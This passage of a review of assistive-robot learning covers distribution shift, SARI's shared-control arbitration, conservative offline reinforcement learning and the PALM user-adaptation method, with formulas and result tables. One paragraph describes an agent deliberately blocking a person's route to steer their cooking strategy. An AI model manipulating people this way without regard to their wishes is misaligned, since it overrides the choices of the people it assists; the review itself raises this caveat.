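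A robot's success can also make later recordings less useful. Jonnavittula and colleagues expect that people who trust the robot will stop steering, so the recordings will no longer show what they would have done themselves. One solution they suggest is to keep only sessions in which the person corrects the robot. Those sessions would overrepresent the robot's failures, which would itself create a distribution shift for a model fitted to them.

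### Handing back control

An assistant can also do less when it doesn't recognise what the person is doing. Older robot arms often chose from a fixed list of goals. In one demonstration by Jonnavittula and colleagues, such a robot had a notepad and a roll of tape on its list, but the person wanted to open a drawer. The robot inferred that the person was heading for the notepad, pulled the arm that way and didn't give up control, so the arm got stuck.

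SARI was designed to avoid this. The arm's movement is

w · (robot's command) + (1 − w) · (person's command),

where w is the robot's share of control. A network learns to tell real recordings from distorted copies of them and uses this to judge whether the person's current input looks familiar. If it does, w rises and the robot takes over more of the work. If it doesn't, w falls towards zero.

In a second study, ten other people used a robot arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour soup and stir. They first tried pouring with a robot trained only to drop, and stirring with one trained only on the other two tasks. On these new tasks, the confidence of CASA, an earlier method that also learns from demonstrations, stayed near the maximum its settings allowed, and CASA slowed people down. SARI's confidence was much lower, and it left people more control. Nine of the ten participants preferred SARI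 to both CASA and no assistance. A disabled person who operates robot arms every day also tried SARI remotely for an hour, but only on tasks the robot had already learned.

The hardest new situations for this method are those that look like old ones. Let d be the distance between the person's old goal and a new one, and let the person's inputs vary with standard deviation σ in both tasks. For an idealised robot that moves along a line, Jonnavittula and colleagues' results imply an average share of control of

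w = exp(−d² / 4σ²) / √(4πσ²),

up to whatever maximum the designers set. The arm's final distance from the new goal is then at most w · d when w is at its maximum and half of that product when it is below. The next table assumes that σ is 10 cm.

| Distance between old and new goal | Largest error if w can reach 1 | Largest error if w is capped at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 5 cm | 3 cm |
| 20 cm | 20 cm | 12 cm |
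| 30 cm | 4.5 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 50 cm | 0.14 cm | 0.14 cm |

When the new goal is 20 cm away, the robot may keep heading for the old one, but at 50 cm it detects the change and stops interfering. In simulations, the actual error was close to the limit for distant goals and below it for near ones. The second study used the cap of 0.6, which always leaves the person some control but also limits how much work the robot can take over.

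Returning control to the person is a good fallback only if they can finish the task alone. It also gives them no help with new tasks until the robot is retrained.

### Avoiding actions that nobody recorded

Caution can also be part of training. Offline reinforcement learning improves a policy using only existing recordings. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) applies it to recordings of two people cooking together, with one of them in the assistant's role. The agent learns a function Q(s, a), which predicts the total reward after the assistant takes action a in state s, rather than practising with a clone. People's reactions affect that prediction directly.

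An action that no recorded cook took could still get a high value by mistake. The method, conservative Q-learning, therefore minimises

(squared prediction error) + α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)],

averaged over the recordings, where the sum runs over all the actions open to the assistant and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two actions, and the recorded one has a value of 6. If the unrecorded one is rated at 8, the bracket equals 2.13, and training pushes that rating down. If it is rated at 2, the bracket is only 0.02. The penalty therefore mainly targets overestimates, which are the errors that a search for the best plan would select. The drawback is that an unrecorded action that really is worth 8 gets the same treatment.

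An agent trained conservatively can still learn strategies that no single recording shows. In Hong and colleagues' task, the standard recordings contain no successful attempts to influence a partner, but the new reward might double if the human delivers the soup or if the soup contains only tomatoes. One recording may show a cook leaving a plate on a counter, and another may show someone picking up a nearby plate. The agent can combine the two and learn to put a plate next to its partner so that the partner will serve the soup. Hong and colleagues report that agents trained this way led real people to perform better on new tasks.

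They also add an estimate of the person's current strategy. An agent might block the way to the onions until the person gives up on them, then stop blocking once it recognises that the person has switched to tomatoes. The agent deliberately causes response shift in this case, which helps only if its reward matches what the person wants. The penalty also does not protect against people reacting differently to being blocked by a machine, since all the partners in the recorded data were human.

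### Recognising an unfamiliar kind of user

A robot may also have to help someone unlike anyone it practised with. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for this problem, PALM. One network summarises the last four steps of interaction as four numbers, and another uses those numbers to predict the person's next movement. The robot chooses its action from the same numbers and what it observes. With a new user, it can keep training the two networks on the movements it sees, without being told whether it is doing well.

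The tests of PALM used simulated users who differed from those in training. In one task, the robot moved a person towards a hidden target and had to work out the direction from how the person pushed back. A quarter of the possible directions never occurred in training. In the other task, the robot scratched an itch on one of four areas of the arms, but it had trained on only three of them. The table compares PALM with an ordinary network that remembers past steps. In the reaching task, a score of 1 means the robot did as well as one that knows the hidden information.

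| Task | PALM, familiar users | PALM, new users | Ordinary network, familiar users | Ordinary network, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Itch along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Itch anywhere | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Itch anywhere, varied effort | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

PALM did better with new users every time, but its score in the reaching task still fell by almost half. In the last task, where users also differed in how much effort they made, it scored poorly even with familiar users. He et al. warn that the method needs a varied and realistic population of simulated users, which they don't yet know how to create, and that it has no safe fallback when its model of a user is wrong. A robot that adapts to new users could use SARI's test of familiarity as a fallback, but neither study tried this.

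### Who took part in the tests

Only three of these remedies have had a live test with people.

| Remedy | Shift or fault it addresses | Tested with |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal-behaviour prior | Covariate shift, such as a new kitchen | Simulated cooks |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | Covariate shift and lasting differences between people | Recordings of people for prediction; a human proxy for assistance |
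| Clone refined by self-play | Covariate shift after the clone's own mistakes | Recordings of people, clones and other proxies |
| MIMIC | Lost variety in a clone's behaviour | Human proxies |
| Repeated data collection | Covariate shift and response shift | Ten people, each with their own model |
| Handing back control | Unfamiliar tasks | Two studies of ten people |
| Conservative offline learning | Overrated actions outside the recordings | People |
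| PALM | Population mismatch | Simulated users |
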